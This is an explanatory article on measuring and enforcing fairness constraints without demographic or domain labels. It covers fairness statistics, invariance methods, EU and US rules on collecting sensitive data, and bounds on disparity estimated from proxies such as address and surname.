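# Fairness Constraints Without Domain Labels

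## What does it mean to satisfy a fairness constraint without domain labels?

Machine-learning models help decide who gets a loan, which scan a radiologist reads first and which job applicants reach an interview. A model that does well on average can do badly in one part of the population, and two research fields address this problem. Researchers in algorithmic fairness compare a model's behaviour across demographic groups. Their basic tool is the fairness constraint, which requires some statistic of the model's predictions to be equal, or nearly equal, across groups. Researchers in domain generalisation compare behaviour across hospitals, years or regions, because they want a model to keep working in settings absent from its training data.

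Both fields usually start from a record of which part of the population each example comes from, but this record is often missing. *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (Wang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of American lenders, who must treat applicants fairly without collecting or using their race, religion, national origin or sex. If such a lender says "our model is fair", what that could mean and how the lender could know it depend first on which fairness constraint the lender has in mind.

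### Domains, groups and four constraints

A domain is a part of the population, or a source of data, within which the data follow one distribution. Let X stand for what the lender knows about an applicant, Y for the outcome (1 if the applicant would repay, 0 if not) and D for the domain. Two domains a and b differ when P(X, Y | D = a) ≠ P(X, Y | D = b). The domain label is the value of D on the applicant's record. It is a group label when the domains are demographic groups, such as those defined by race, sex or age band, or those groups crossed with the outcome. Usage varies, and *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning* (Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel, 2021) treats "domain", "environment" and "group" as interchangeable.

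Suppose the lender has 100 applicants from group A and 100 from group B. Suppose also, unrealistically, that it eventually learns who would have repaid, even among those it refused.

| | Group A | Group B | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| Would repay | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Approved, would repay | 48 | 32 | 80 |
| Approved, would default | 8 | 12 | 20 |
| Approved in all | 56 | 44 | 100 |
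| Wrong decisions | 20 | 20 | 40 |

Demographic parity holds when each group receives the favourable decision at the same rate, or P(Ŷ = 1 | D = A) = P(Ŷ = 1 | D = B), where Ŷ is the decision and D is the group. This lender approves 56% of one group and 44% of the other, so it misses parity by 12 percentage points. For more than two groups, *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* (Tomar, 2025) defines the gap as the highest approval rate minus the lowest.

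Equalised odds comes from *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016), by Hardt, Price and Srebro. The decision may depend on the group only through the true outcome:

P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, D = A) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, D = B), for y = 0 and y = 1.

The condition requires equal true-positive rates when y = 1 and equal false-positive rates when y = 0. The lender meets it exactly because it approves 80% of good payers and 20% of defaulters in both groups. Requiring only equal true-positive rates is called equal opportunity.

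Sufficiency requires that, among people with the same score S, the outcome is equally frequent in each group: P(Y = 1 | S = s, D = A) = P(Y = 1 | S = s, D = B) for every s. If we treat approval itself as the score, sufficiency fails, because 48 of 56 approved applicants in group A would repay (86%), compared with 32 of 44 in group B (73%).

Worst-group error is the model's highest error rate in any group, the maximum over d of P(Ŷ ≠ Y | D = d). Here it is 20%. Lower is better, and setting an upper limit on it makes it a constraint.

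One model in the table meets equalised odds and has equal error rates but fails parity and sufficiency. Better engineering cannot always remove such conflicts. If scores had the same distribution in both groups (parity) and each score corresponded to the same repayment rate in both (sufficiency), the two groups would have to repay equally often overall, and ours do not. Improving one measure also may not improve another. Wang and colleagues report experiments in which methods aimed at the worst-off group did not necessarily improve parity. A claim that a model "satisfies a fairness constraint" therefore needs to name the constraint and the groups.

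### The same conditions under another name

Invariance methods grew out of a different worry, that a model will rely on a spurious feature, one whose relation to the outcome changes from domain to domain. Colored MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits tinted red or green, illustrates the problem. The task is to tell the digits 0–4 from the digits 5–9. Colour is spurious because it agrees with the label 90% of the time in one training domain, 80% in the other, and only 10% in the test domain. Shape is an invariant feature, one whose relation to the outcome stays the same, but it predicts the training labels less well than colour because a quarter of the labels were flipped at random. Empirical risk minimisation (ERM), the standard training method, which minimises average loss over all examples, therefore produces a model that relies on colour. In the experiments of Creager and colleagues,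 ERM scored 86.3% in training and 13.8% on the test.

Now treat colour as a score and the two training domains as groups. Among images of one colour, the positive label has a frequency of 90% in the first domain and 80% in the second; for the other colour the figures are 10% and 20%. The same score means different things in different domains, which is a failure of sufficiency, with an average gap of 0.1. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) is a training method designed to close this gap. It looks for a representation Φ(X), that is, a set of features computed from the input, such that

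For every value h, the expected value of Y given Φ(X) = h is the same in all domains: E[Y | Φ(X) = h, D = a] = E[Y | Φ(X) = h, D = b] for all domains a and b.

When Y is 0 or 1, the expectation is a probability, and replacing Φ(X) with a score gives the definition of sufficiency above. The practical version of IRM penalizes, for each domain, the size of the gradient of that domain's loss with respect to a fixed multiplier on the model's output. The gradient is zero when no small rescaling of the output would reduce that domain's loss, so a low penalty in every domain suggests that one classifier suits them all. Given the true domain labels, IRM reached 65.5% accuracy on the test digits, where a model that relies on shape can expect at most 75%.

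Creager and colleagues set out a table of such pairs, in which each method matches or optimises a statistic conditional on the domain. Liu, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety*, work through the correspondence definition by definition. Put together, the two accounts give this picture:

| Statistic | Domain generalisation | Fairness |
|---|---|---|
| E[Y given Φ(X), D], equal across domains | IRM | Sufficiency |
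| Distribution of Φ(X) or Ŷ given Y and D, equal across domains | Class-conditional matching | Equalised odds |
| Distribution of Φ(X) given D, equal across domains | Marginal matching | Demographic parity |
| Average loss given D, equal across domains | Risk extrapolation | Equal risk across groups |
| Largest average loss in any domain, as low as possible | Group DRO | Worst-group error |

The second and third rows hold because the final decision is computed from the features. If the features have the same distribution in every domain, so does anything computed from them, including the final decision. If they have the same distribution among good payers in every domain, so do decisions about good payers. Sufficiency is easier to lose, because a lender whose score satisfies it can violate it by turning the score into a yes or no. Approved applicants in one group may tend to have higher scores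 than approved applicants in the other. For the first row, Liu and colleagues therefore add the condition that Φ(X) contains nothing superfluous for predicting Y, in which case the final score inherits sufficiency.

The last row covers distributionally robust optimisation (DRO), which trains a model to minimise the worst average loss over a set of reweighted versions of the data. Group DRO reweights only whole domains, so the worst case is the domain with the highest loss. Its standard test is Waterbirds, a set of pictures of land birds and water birds pasted onto backgrounds of land or water. Only 56 of the 4,795 training pictures show a water bird on land. Creager and colleagues found that ERM was right on 97.3% of test pictures on average, but on only 60.3% in its worst combination of bird and background. Group DRO, which used the labels for those combinations, raised the worst figure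 to 84.6% and lowered the average by 0.7 points.

Fairness and domain generalisation use the same formulas for different purposes. In fairness work, law or ethics determines the groups, and equality between them is the goal itself. In domain generalisation, equality across the training domains is a means of doing well in a new one, so any division of the data that exposes the spurious feature will do. When labels are missing, an algorithm that sorts examples into artificial domains may therefore make an invariance method work even if those domains don't match any recorded hospital or region. But a lender that has equalised its approval rates across artificial groups still doesn't know whether it approves men and women at equal rates.

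### Where the labels enter

Domain labels have four uses over a model's lifetime, and a lender may have them for some but not others.

1. Training. The method needs D to compute its penalty or its weights. Both the IRM penalty and the maximum in group DRO run over domains.
2. Tuning. Somebody has to choose the learning rate, the strength of the penalty, the moment to stop and the model to keep, and the usual yardstick is a per-group figure on held-out data.
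3. Auditing. An auditor needs D to calculate any of the four statistics for the finished model.
4. Prediction. Some methods apply a different rule to each group and so need the label of every new applicant. The equalised-odds threshold optimiser in Tomar's experiments fits an ordinary model first, then learns a separate cut-off for each group on a quarter of the data.

Tuning is the easiest of these to overlook. Creager and colleagues trained a model to detect toxic comments without group labels, but they tuned every method in the comparison for worst-group accuracy on a labelled validation set. They acknowledge that most users will not have such a set and that their results are therefore optimistic. In a paper's title or abstract, "without group labels" often means only that the model was trained without them.

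Tomar separated the uses of the labels in an experiment with American census data and four prediction tasks. The experiment hid between 20% and 100% of the race and sex labels from training and from adjustments at prediction time, but kept all of them for model selection and evaluation. When every label was hidden from training and prediction, the candidate methods reduced to ERM. One of them, for instance, blends examples that share an outcome but come from different labelled groups, which it cannot do without group labels. The selection rule then broke ties between identical models by alphabetical order. We know this only because the evaluation labels were kept. According to Tomar, without them the audit could not have established who benefited, who was harmed or whether the disparity had changed.

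### Existence, attainment and verification

The sentence "this model satisfies the constraint" contains three claims that need separate evidence: a model that meets the constraint exists, the method found it, and somebody can show that it did.

For two of the constraints, demographic parity and equalised odds, it is trivial to show that a satisfying rule exists. A lender that approves everybody has an approval rate, a true-positive rate and a false-positive rate of 100% in every group, so it meets both constraints for race, for sex and for groups that nobody has thought of. A lottery with fixed odds also meets them, apart from chance variation. In either case, the lender can prove this without labels by publishing the rule, because the rule ignores everything about the applicant.

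A constant score satisfies sufficiency only when the groups repay equally often, so the lender with rates of 60% and 40% cannot satisfy it this way. However, a useful score can. The ideal score P(Y = 1 | X) satisfies sufficiency for every group that X determines. Among applicants with a score of 0.7, for example, 70% repay in each such group. Ordinary training approximates that score, and Lydia Liu, Simchowitz and Hardt showed in 2019 that, for a class of convex losses, ERM comes close to sufficiency without a fairness constraint. Creager and colleagues point out that the theorem does not extend to neural network representations. It also does not guarantee this when the features fail to reveal the group.

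*Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* notes that a perfect predictor, with Ŷ = Y, always satisfies equalised odds. It fails demographic parity whenever the groups repay at different rates. Perfect prediction, however, is only possible when the features determine the outcome. When they don't, Pinzón, Palamidessi and colleagues (2021) found in *On the impossibility of non-trivial accuracy under fairness constraints* that, for some data, no model that satisfies even equal opportunity is more accurate than the best constant model.

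Their small numerical example, scaled up to 800 loan applicants, has two groups of 400. The first group has 300 applicants with a weak credit record, of whom 45% repay, and 100 with a strong one, of whom 75% repay. The second has 200 with a weak record, of whom 75% repay, and 200 with a strong one, of whom 80% repay. The most accurate rule refuses only the 300 weak-record applicants in the first group and gets 550 decisions right, or 68.75%. It approves everyone in the second group who would repay, but only 75 of the 210 in the first, a true-positive rate of 36%. To close that gap, the lender can refuse some applicants in the second group who would repay, or approve some of the 300, most of whom would default. Approving more of the 300 loses less accuracy, and this remains true until the lender approves everybody. That gives 520 right decisions, or 65%, and no rule with equal true-positive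 rates does better. Equalised odds includes equal opportunity, so its maximum accuracy is also 65%.

Pinzón and colleagues prove that such data exist for essentially any set of features with at least two values. They do not show that such data are common, and they give a condition under which equal opportunity is compatible with accuracy better than a constant classifier's. The theorem means that no algorithm is guaranteed to find a useful model that meets the constraint, because one may not exist.

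Whether a model meets a fairness constraint depends on the algorithm and the data, and the results can disappoint even when labels are plentiful. In Tomar's experiments, the threshold optimiser often narrowed the race or sex gap it targeted, but it lost 13.3 percentage points of accuracy in the population and 13.3 in the worst-off combination of race and sex. Plain accuracy exaggerates the damage because it rewards a model for predicting the majority outcome. With the two outcomes weighted equally, the losses were 5.7 points in the population and 3.2 in the worst-off group. On either measure, the method moved towards equality by making predictions worse for nearly everyone, and the constant lender is the extreme case of this. Only 1.7% of the cases in which the method improved a gap stayed within one point of ERM's accuracy, the tolerance in Tomar's rule for an acceptable model.

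### Two hundred applicants and no group column

For verification we can return to the first lender and delete the group column from its file. It still knows that it had 200 applicants and approved 100. If it also knows that the two groups are of equal size, their approval rates p_A and p_B must satisfy

½ p_A + ½ p_B = ½.

That is one equation with two unknowns. Rates of 50% and 50% solve it, and so do 70% and 30%, or 100% and 0%. The pooled data fit perfect parity and a gap of 40 points equally well. A larger sample would not help, since two million applicants with the same overall rate would give the same equation. Statisticians would say the parity gap is not identified, because the distribution of the observed data and the stated assumptions do not together fix it to a single value.

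Knowing the outcomes is not enough either. Suppose the lender knows from its own file that 80 of the approved applicants would repay and 20 would default, and learns from an outside survey that 60 people in group A and 40 in group B would repay. Each row below is consistent with these numbers.

| Approval rate, A / B | True-positive rate, A / B | False-positive rate, A / B | Error rate, A / B |
|---|---|---|---|
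| 56% / 44% | 80% / 80% | 20% / 20% | 20% / 20% |
| 50% / 50% | 67% / 100% | 25% / 17% | 30% / 10% |
| 70% / 30% | 100% / 50% | 25% / 17% | 10% / 30% |

The first row is the original lender, which meets equalised odds. In the second row, the lender meets demographic parity but cannot show it. In the third, it meets none of the constraints, yet its file looks the same.

The survey narrows the possibilities. Group B contains only 40 good payers, so at least 40 of the 80 approved good payers belong to group A, and at most 60 do. Any number of the 20 approved defaulters may also belong to A. A's approval rate therefore lies between 40% and 80%, and the gap between the groups runs from 20 points in favour of B to 60 points in favour of A. *Beyond Internal Data* (2025) describes how to compute such a range in general, by deriving every joint distribution that fits the separate pieces of data and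 calculating the fairness measure for each. Invariance has a similar difficulty, since colour and shape both predict the label in pooled digits and nothing in the data shows which one is stable.

Worst-group error is a little easier to bound from pooled data, because a group cannot contain more errors than the whole dataset. With 40 wrong decisions among 200 applicants and two groups of 100, the worse-off group has an error rate between 20% and 40%. The upper bound is the overall error rate divided by the group's share of the population, so it is least useful for small groups. If one group had only 20 members, all 20 could be among the 40 applicants who received wrong decisions.

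## Why are domain and demographic labels missing?

In the last example, we deleted the lender's group column. Many real lenders never had one, and the reason affects what they can do about it. If the law bans collecting group labels, every record is unlabelled, while if applicants can choose whether to answer, some records are labelled but they are seldom a random sample. A hospital that didn't record which scanner took an image may be able to find out from its archive, but a lender has no archive that lists the ethnicity of applicants who were never asked.

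### European law

Article 9 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, prohibits processing "special categories" of personal data unless an exception applies. These categories are racial or ethnic origin, political opinions, religious or philosophical beliefs, trade-union membership, genetic data, biometric data used to identify someone, health, sex life and sexual orientation. Sex and age are not on the list, so a European lender can more easily compare its approval rates for men and women than for ethnic groups.

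Article 9 of the GDPR's prohibition on processing special-category data can also cover inferred data. In 2022, the EU's Court of Justice held in case C-184/20 that publishing the name of an official's partner counted as processing such data because it could indirectly reveal the official's sexual orientation. A lender that estimates ethnicity from surnames may therefore still be subject to Article 9.

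The two most relevant exceptions are explicit consent, which produces labels only for the people who give it, and Article 9(2)(g), which permits processing for reasons of substantial public interest on the basis of EU or national law. For detecting and correcting bias, that law is now Article 4a of the AI Act. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), formally Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, replaced the narrower Article 10(5) with this article, effective 27 July 2026.

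Who may use the exception depends on whether they are a provider or a deployer, and on whether the AI system is high-risk. A provider develops an AI system, or has it developed, and supplies it under its own name, while a deployer uses one. High-risk systems carry the Act's heaviest compliance duties and include most systems that score individuals' creditworthiness.

| Who wants to process sensitive data | Old Article 10(5) | Article 4a | Duty to look for bias |
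|---|---|---|---|
| Provider of a high-risk system | Permitted | Permitted | Yes, under Article 10(2), once the high-risk rules apply |
| Deployer of a high-risk system | Not covered | Permitted | Article 4a creates none |
| Provider or deployer of any other AI system or model | Not covered | Permitted | Article 4a creates none |

A bank that buys its scoring model from a vendor falls in the second row. Under the old article, only the vendor could have relied on the exception, although the bank deals with the applicants. The preamble to Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 justifies the extension by noting that deployers can cause bias too, and that bias can arise in systems outside the high-risk list, such as tools that score applications for public permits. Everyone in the second and third rows may use the exception only to address biases likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights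 or lead to unlawful discrimination.

In every row the processing must be "strictly necessary", and the organisation must meet all six of these conditions:

1. Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job effectively.
2. Technical limits restrict re-use of the data, and the organisation applies state-of-the-art security and privacy measures, including pseudonymisation.
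3. Only authorised people bound by confidentiality have access, and the organisation controls and documents that access.
4. No other party receives the data or gains access to them.
5. The organisation deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
6. Its records explain why the processing was strictly necessary and why other data could not have served.

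The preamble describes these as the safeguards of the old Article 10(5), so the reform extends the exception to more users without changing its conditions. Those conditions suit a one-off audit better than other uses of labels. The fourth, read literally, stops a bank from passing its labels to the vendor or an outside auditor. The fifth makes it hard to keep labels for checking next year's model. The exception is built around temporary access, so it is a poor fit for a model that needs every new applicant's ethnicity to choose a threshold.

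Under the first condition, a lender that can detect a disparity effectively with other data loses its Article 4a justification for processing the sensitive data. Better methods for working without labels could therefore make labels harder to obtain lawfully. Much depends on how regulators interpret "effectively", since a rough estimate may reveal a large gap but miss a small one.

Two data protection bodies commented on the draft in January 2026: the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national authorities, and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees the EU's own institutions. In *EDPB-EDPS Joint Opinion 1/2026* (2026), they supported a wider exception in principle, because uncorrected bias may put more people at risk than the extra processing does. But they objected to the European Commission's loose wording, which required processing to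 be only "necessary" for providers of high-risk systems and "necessary and proportionate" for the rest. The final text requires strict necessity throughout, as the two bodies wanted.

The EDPB and EDPS had less success in asking that, for systems outside the high-risk list, the exception cover only sufficiently serious risks. The final text names the relevant kinds of harm but sets no separate threshold for how serious they must be. They also found it unclear whether the draft created a duty to look for bias in systems that are not high-risk, and Article 4a now expressly rules one out. The AI Act therefore permits most organisations to measure bias but does not require them to. Even high-risk providers received the permission before their obligations applied, because the same regulation postponed those obligations.

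### American lending

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) forbids creditors to discriminate by race, colour, religion, national origin, sex, marital status or age, among other grounds. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) implements the act through Regulation B, in which *§ 1002.5 Rules concerning requests for information* bars a creditor from asking about an applicant's race, colour, religion, national origin or sex unless an exception applies. The ban does not cover age, so a credit-card company can compare approval rates by age band from its own records, but it has no race data for the same comparison.

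One exception is the self-test, in which a creditor checks its own compliance with ECOA. The creditor may ask the forbidden questions if it tells applicants that answering is optional, why it wants the information, and that federal law prohibits discrimination based on their answers or refusal to answer. Where relevant, it must add that it will record some characteristics by sight or from the surname if they don't answer. A car lender could therefore collect labels for an audit, but the exception does not give it general permission to collect them for training a model or setting a different threshold for each group.

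The rule is the opposite for home loans. The CFPB's *§ 1002.13 Information for monitoring purposes* requires lenders to ask for an applicant's ethnicity, race, sex, marital status and age when the applicant wants to buy or refinance their main home with a loan secured on it. The requirement does not cover holiday homes or loans taken out mainly for home improvements. A bank may therefore have a customer's race on file from her mortgage application but no record of it when she applies for a car loan. Small-business lending is due to move closer to the mortgage model on 1 January 2028, when covered lenders must start complying with a separate CFPB data-collection rule.

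Until 2026, creditors who could not ask about race still had a strong federal reason to find out how their decisions affected different races. Regulation B recognised two kinds of discrimination. Disparate treatment means treating applicants differently because of a protected characteristic. Disparate impact means applying a neutral policy that disadvantages one group more than others. Under the "effects test", such a policy could be unlawful even if the lender did not intend to discriminate, unless it met a legitimate business need that the lender could not reasonably meet as well in a way that had less disparate impact. Our lender would therefore have wanted to find its 12-point approval gap before a regulator or a plaintiff did.

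The CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026) removed the test from the regulation, which now states that ECOA does not provide for it. The final rule appeared in the Federal Register on 22 April and took effect on 21 July. Neutral criteria remain unlawful only if they work as proxies for a protected characteristic and somebody designed or applied them intending to favour or disfavour people on that basis. The gap alone would no longer put our lender in breach of ECOA, as the Bureau interprets it.

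The legal dispute is about whether ECOA's wording covers effects. The CFPB argues that ECOA lacks language about effects, such as the Fair Housing Act's "otherwise make unavailable", and that regulators relied on legislative history alone when they adopted the effects test in 1977. It also worries that liability for effects pushes lenders to consider race. Opponents reply that Congress meant "on the basis of" to cover effects, and the consumer-law organisation NCLC, in *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections*, contrasts the change with 50 years of consistent authority. The Supreme Court has never decided the question.

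Whichever side is right about the law, the rule gives lenders less federal reason to measure disparate impact. The CFPB expects lenders to save money on "creating, testing, validating, and auditing models" for disparate impact. Some commenters who supported the rule asked the Bureau to confirm that lenders could still check their compliance with proxy analysis, which estimates applicants' demographics. The Bureau declined to add this to the regulation, saying the necessary guidance would be too detailed. It conceded that some consumers may be more likely to be refused credit or to pay more, but said it could not estimate how many, partly because it lacked relevant data.

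Lenders still have some reasons to measure gaps between demographic groups. A gap might serve as evidence of intentional discrimination, and the Bureau left courts to decide how much such a gap proves. The Fair Housing Act still supports disparate-impact claims over home loans. State law can go further than ECOA as the Bureau now reads it, and the law firm Cooley warns lenders in *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* that state fair-lending statutes may still impose liability for discriminatory effects. State enforcement already extends beyond mortgages. In 2025, the student lender Earnest agreed to pay $2.5 million to settle allegations by the Massachusetts attorney general, including that its automated underwriting had disadvantaged Black and Hispanic applicants.

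The federal rules leave measurement strongest in mortgage lending, where it was already easiest because lenders hold race and sex data. Mortgage lenders also face federal liability for effects. For car loans and credit cards, lenders generally lack the data and, under the new rule, do not face that liability. A lawsuit challenging the rule, filed in May 2026 by the National Fair Housing Alliance and three other plaintiffs, could change this. But according to Consumer Finance Monitor, the plaintiffs did not ask the court to suspend the rule, and briefing runs to January 2027.

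### Refusal, cost and contested categories

Even when an organization is allowed to ask for demographic data, people may not provide it. Mortgage applicants may decline to state their ethnicity, race or sex, and the CFPB then requires the lender to record these from the applicant's appearance or surname as far as possible. If an application arrives by post with the questions blank, the lender need not ask again. A "race" column in a mortgage file can therefore contain applicants' own answers, loan officers' guesses and blanks. Where nobody fills in the blanks, most of the column may be empty, as at LinkedIn, where the self-identification rate is about 6%.

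A low response rate makes estimates less precise, but selective response is worse because it can reverse a finding. Suppose our lender asks its 200 applicants for their group. In group A, half the applicants answer, regardless of whether the lender later approves them. In group B, applicants with weak finances are warier of the question, so 33 of the 44 approved applicants answer, but only 21 of the 56 refused applicants do.

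| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| True approval rate | 56 of 100 (56%) | 44 of 100 (44%) |
| Answered the question | 50 | 54 |
| Approval rate among those who answered | 28 of 50 (56%) | 33 of 54 (61%) |

Group B appears 5 points ahead in the labelled records but is actually 12 points behind. The response rates, 50% and 54%, do not reveal this error. To correct the figure, the lender would need to know how the decision to answer relates to creditworthiness within each group, and people who don't answer provide no direct evidence of that.

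Labels are scarce even where the law allows them, because collecting them costs money. Civil Comments, a public collection of about two million online comments, has toxicity ratings for every comment, but crowd workers labeled the identities mentioned in only about 450,000. Those labels describe the people a comment discusses, so the writer's group is still unknown. Lenders instead pay for forms, systems and training. The CFPB estimated that writing procedures and training staff for its small-business data rule, as it stood in 2023, would cost each institution a one-off $5,600 to $9,600. That is modest for a large bank, but a lender gets no benefit from the spending unless somebody uses the data.

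Anyone who collects labels must first choose the categories. Regulation B lets mortgage lenders record race under five broad headings, one of them "Asian", or use a longer list of subcategories, and lenders may switch between the two from one application to the next. An analyst who pools such records can compare only the broad headings. If a lender approves 60% of applicants in one Asian subgroup and 40% in another of equal size, the pooled file shows a single approval rate of 50%, which hides the difference. Applicants may also choose more than one race, so the analyst has to decide whether someone who chooses two belongs to both groups, to neither or to a third.

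Sometimes nobody knows that a category matters until a model has failed on it. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Dunnmon and colleagues, 2020) examined a model that detects collapsed lungs on chest X-rays. The model ranked an image with the condition above one without it 87% of the time overall. This rose to 94% for patients who already had a chest drain, the usual treatment, and fell to 77% for those who did not, who most need the diagnosis. The dataset had labels for collapsed lungs but not for chest drains, so the researchers had to label the drains themselves from the images.

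### How site, device and date disappear

Records of which hospital took an X-ray also go missing, even though few people object to keeping them. This is partly because of privacy rules. Under American health-privacy law, hospitals can de-identify patient data by removing a list of details that includes most geographic units smaller than a state, dates more precise than a year, and device identifiers and serial numbers. This protects patients, but it may also remove the variables that an invariance method would use to define its domains.

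Many of the other missing labels disappear when datasets are merged. While each hospital's images sit in their own folder, the folder name is the domain label, so nobody stores it in a column. The label is lost when someone copies the images into one directory, renames the files and publishes them. A later team combines that collection with others, perhaps including one of the collection's own sources. Roberts, Driggs and colleagues described these "Frankenstein datasets" in a 2021 review of models for detecting COVID-19 from chest images. Developers who did not know where their images came from could test a model on the same images they had used to train it.

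The review also found that some developers used X-rays of children aged one to five as comparison images, while their COVID-19 images came from adults. A model could score well on such data by distinguishing children from adults. Recording each image's source would expose the problem but not fix it. If all the COVID-19 images come from one source and all the comparison images from another, no source contains both outcomes, so a method that looks for relationships within each domain cannot compare the two outcomes in any of them.

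Images can still reveal which hospital they came from after a dataset loses its hospital labels. In 2018, Zech and colleagues trained a neural network to recognise which hospital system had produced a chest X-ray, and it was right more than 99.9% of the time. Analysts may therefore be able to reconstruct lost labels. But a diagnostic model can also learn to use the hospital as a spurious feature, and its developers would have no labels with which to detect this. Saving the original source, device and date in a restricted file takes little effort when datasets are merged, and recovering them later takes far more.

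### Should organisations collect demographic data?

Missing demographic labels have no such simple fix, because collecting them can itself do harm. In *Demographic-Reliant Algorithmic Fairness* (2022), Andrus and Villeneuve list the risks to individuals as loss of privacy, being misclassified, and having their data used in ways they did not expect. For example, records of sexual orientation collected for a fairness audit could be leaked or used against people by a later government.

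Other risks fall on whole communities. Collecting data in the name of fairness can extend surveillance of people whom institutions already watch closely. Fixed categories can misrepresent what it means to belong to a group. An organisation that chooses both the categories and the fairness statistic also takes away the power of the people concerned to define unfair treatment. Andrus and Villeneuve want these questions settled before and during collection, though they do not rule out collecting such data. They reject the idea that enough data and clever methods can overcome discrimination by themselves.

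The Center for Democracy and Technology, an American digital-rights organisation, discusses how to measure demographic disparities in its 2024 report *Navigating Demographic Measurement for Fairness and Equity*. Organisations can hardly find and correct disparities between groups without information about those groups. The report treats the sensitivity of the data as a reason to handle them carefully. It describes several methods, some of which require no new data from individuals, and protections such as encryption, short retention and keeping the data away from the teams that build the product.

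Both positions make collection depend on governance, but they place the burden of proof differently. Andrus and Villeneuve argue that an organisation should first show that collection will help the people it categorises. The case for measurement starts from the harm that missing data can hide. A lender that never asks about race can still disadvantage a racial group through postcodes or employment histories, and nobody will be able to show it. Tomar's audit, which depended on the retained evaluation labels, supports this argument for measurement.

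Measurement, however, helps applicants only if somebody acts on the result, while the privacy risk begins as soon as the data exist. The case for collecting labels is therefore strongest where a regulator or court will act on a bad result, or a binding internal rule requires the lender to do so. The American rule of 2026 removes one such response. The case also depends on how the labels will be used. An audit needs labels only for a sample of applicants, which can be stored separately and soon deleted, provided the sample includes enough people from the smallest group. If the lender sets group-specific thresholds, it needs every applicant's label for as long as it uses those thresholds.

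## Can unfairness be measured without group labels?

A lender that holds no group labels can combine its applicants' addresses and its lending decisions with census data on the ethnic make-up of each area. Neither source records both an applicant's ethnicity and the lender's decision, so together they narrow the range of possible approval gaps between groups but rarely determine the exact gap.

### Two files and a shared variable

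*Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination* (Kallus, Mao and Zhou, 2019) shows how much an analyst can learn from such a pair of files. The main file holds the decision Ŷ, perhaps the outcome Y, and a proxy Z such as a postcode. The auxiliary file holds the group D and the same proxy. The files share no personal identifier, so the analyst can match areas but not individuals.

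Take the lender with 200 applicants, 100 from each group, and 100 approvals. Suppose its applicants live in two areas of equal size.

| | North | South |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 100 | 100 |
| Share belonging to group B | 80% | 20% |
| Approval rate | 40% | 60% |

At least 20 of the 40 people approved in North must belong to group B, because group A has only 20 applicants there. All 40 could, because B has 80. In South, B's 20 applicants could all be among the 60 approved, or none of them could, because A has 80 applicants there. The lender therefore approved between 20 and 60 of B's 100 applicants, and the rest of its 100 approvals went to A's 100 applicants. B's approval rate minus A's could be anywhere from −60 points (20% against 80%) to +20 points (60% against 40%).

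The same reasoning works for any number of areas. In area z, let p be the approval rate and s the share of applicants who belong to B. The share who both belong to B and win approval must satisfy

max(0, p + s − 1) ≤ P(Ŷ = 1, D = B | Z = z) ≤ min(p, s).

Statisticians call these limits the Fréchet–Hoeffding bounds. B's lowest and highest possible approval rates are the averages of the lower and upper limits over the areas, weighted by number of applicants and divided by B's share of all applicants. With two groups, B's rate is highest when A's is lowest, which gives one end of the range for the gap. Kallus and colleagues proved that every value in this range fits both files, and no value outside it does. The gap is then partially identified, meaning that the data narrow it to a range but not to a single value.

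Before the lender looked at addresses, any gap from −100 to +100 points was possible. The address data rule out more than half of that range, but the lender still can't tell which group is behind. More segregated areas would narrow the range further. If B's shares were 95% and 5%, the range would run from −30 to −10, and the lender would know that B was behind but not by exactly how much. A proxy that predicts the decision also narrows the range. The range shrinks to a single value when, for every value of the proxy, either the group or the decision is certain.

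Analysts who want one number usually assume that decisions are independent of group within each area. B's 80 applicants in North then have the area's 40% approval rate, which gives 32 approvals, and its 20 applicants in South have a 60% rate, which gives 12. B's overall rate is 44%, A's is 56%, and the gap is −12 points. These are this lender's true rates, so the assumption gives the right answer here. But a lender with a true gap of −60 points could have the same two files, and the assumption would still give −12. Kallus and colleagues consider the assumption unrealistic for proxies such as surname and location, which seldom capture everything that connects a person's group with the decision.

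The bounds extend to equalised odds if the lender also knows who would repay, but the number of good payers in each group is then also unknown. B's true-positive rate is highest when B has as many of the approved good payers and as few of the refused ones as the data allow.

The ranges can be wide on real data. Kallus and colleagues used American mortgage applications from 2011 and 2012, which include self-reported race, so they could compare the bounds with the true gap. Their main file held 14,903 applications from people earning up to $100,000, and they tried county, income and both together as the proxy for race. Every range contained the true gap, but none was narrow enough to rule out a gap of zero. Sampling error was small, so more applications would have done little to narrow the ranges. Assuming that the link between race and approval changes gradually with income narrowed the income-based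 range only slightly. In a second case, on doses of the blood thinner warfarin, genetic markers predicted race much better and the ranges were narrow.

These bounds still assume that the group shares in the auxiliary file hold for the lender's applicants, but the census describes residents. If B makes up 80% of North's residents but only 60% of its applicants, all 40 approvals there could have gone to A. The calculation above excluded that possibility, so the true gap might lie outside the range.

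### Guessing group membership from name and address

The best-known way to build a proxy for race is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which uses census tables to turn a surname and an address into a probability for each racial or ethnic group. For example, an applicant might have a surname that belongs to group A in 60% of cases and to group B in 40%, and live in a postcode that houses 1 in 10,000 of all A's and 4 in 10,000 of all B's.

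1. Look up the surname to get P(group | surname), here 0.6 for A and 0.4 for B.
2. Look up what share of each group's national population lives in the postcode, P(place | group), here 0.0001 and 0.0004.
3. Multiply the two figures for each group, which gives 0.00006 for A and 0.00016 for B.
4. Divide each product by their sum, so that the probabilities add up to one. The applicant has a 27% chance of belonging to A and a 73% chance of belonging to B.

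The multiplication is valid only if surname and place are independent within each group, and they often aren't. For example, American census tables put people of Vietnamese and Indian descent in one broad Asian category, although their surnames differ and they tend to live in different places.

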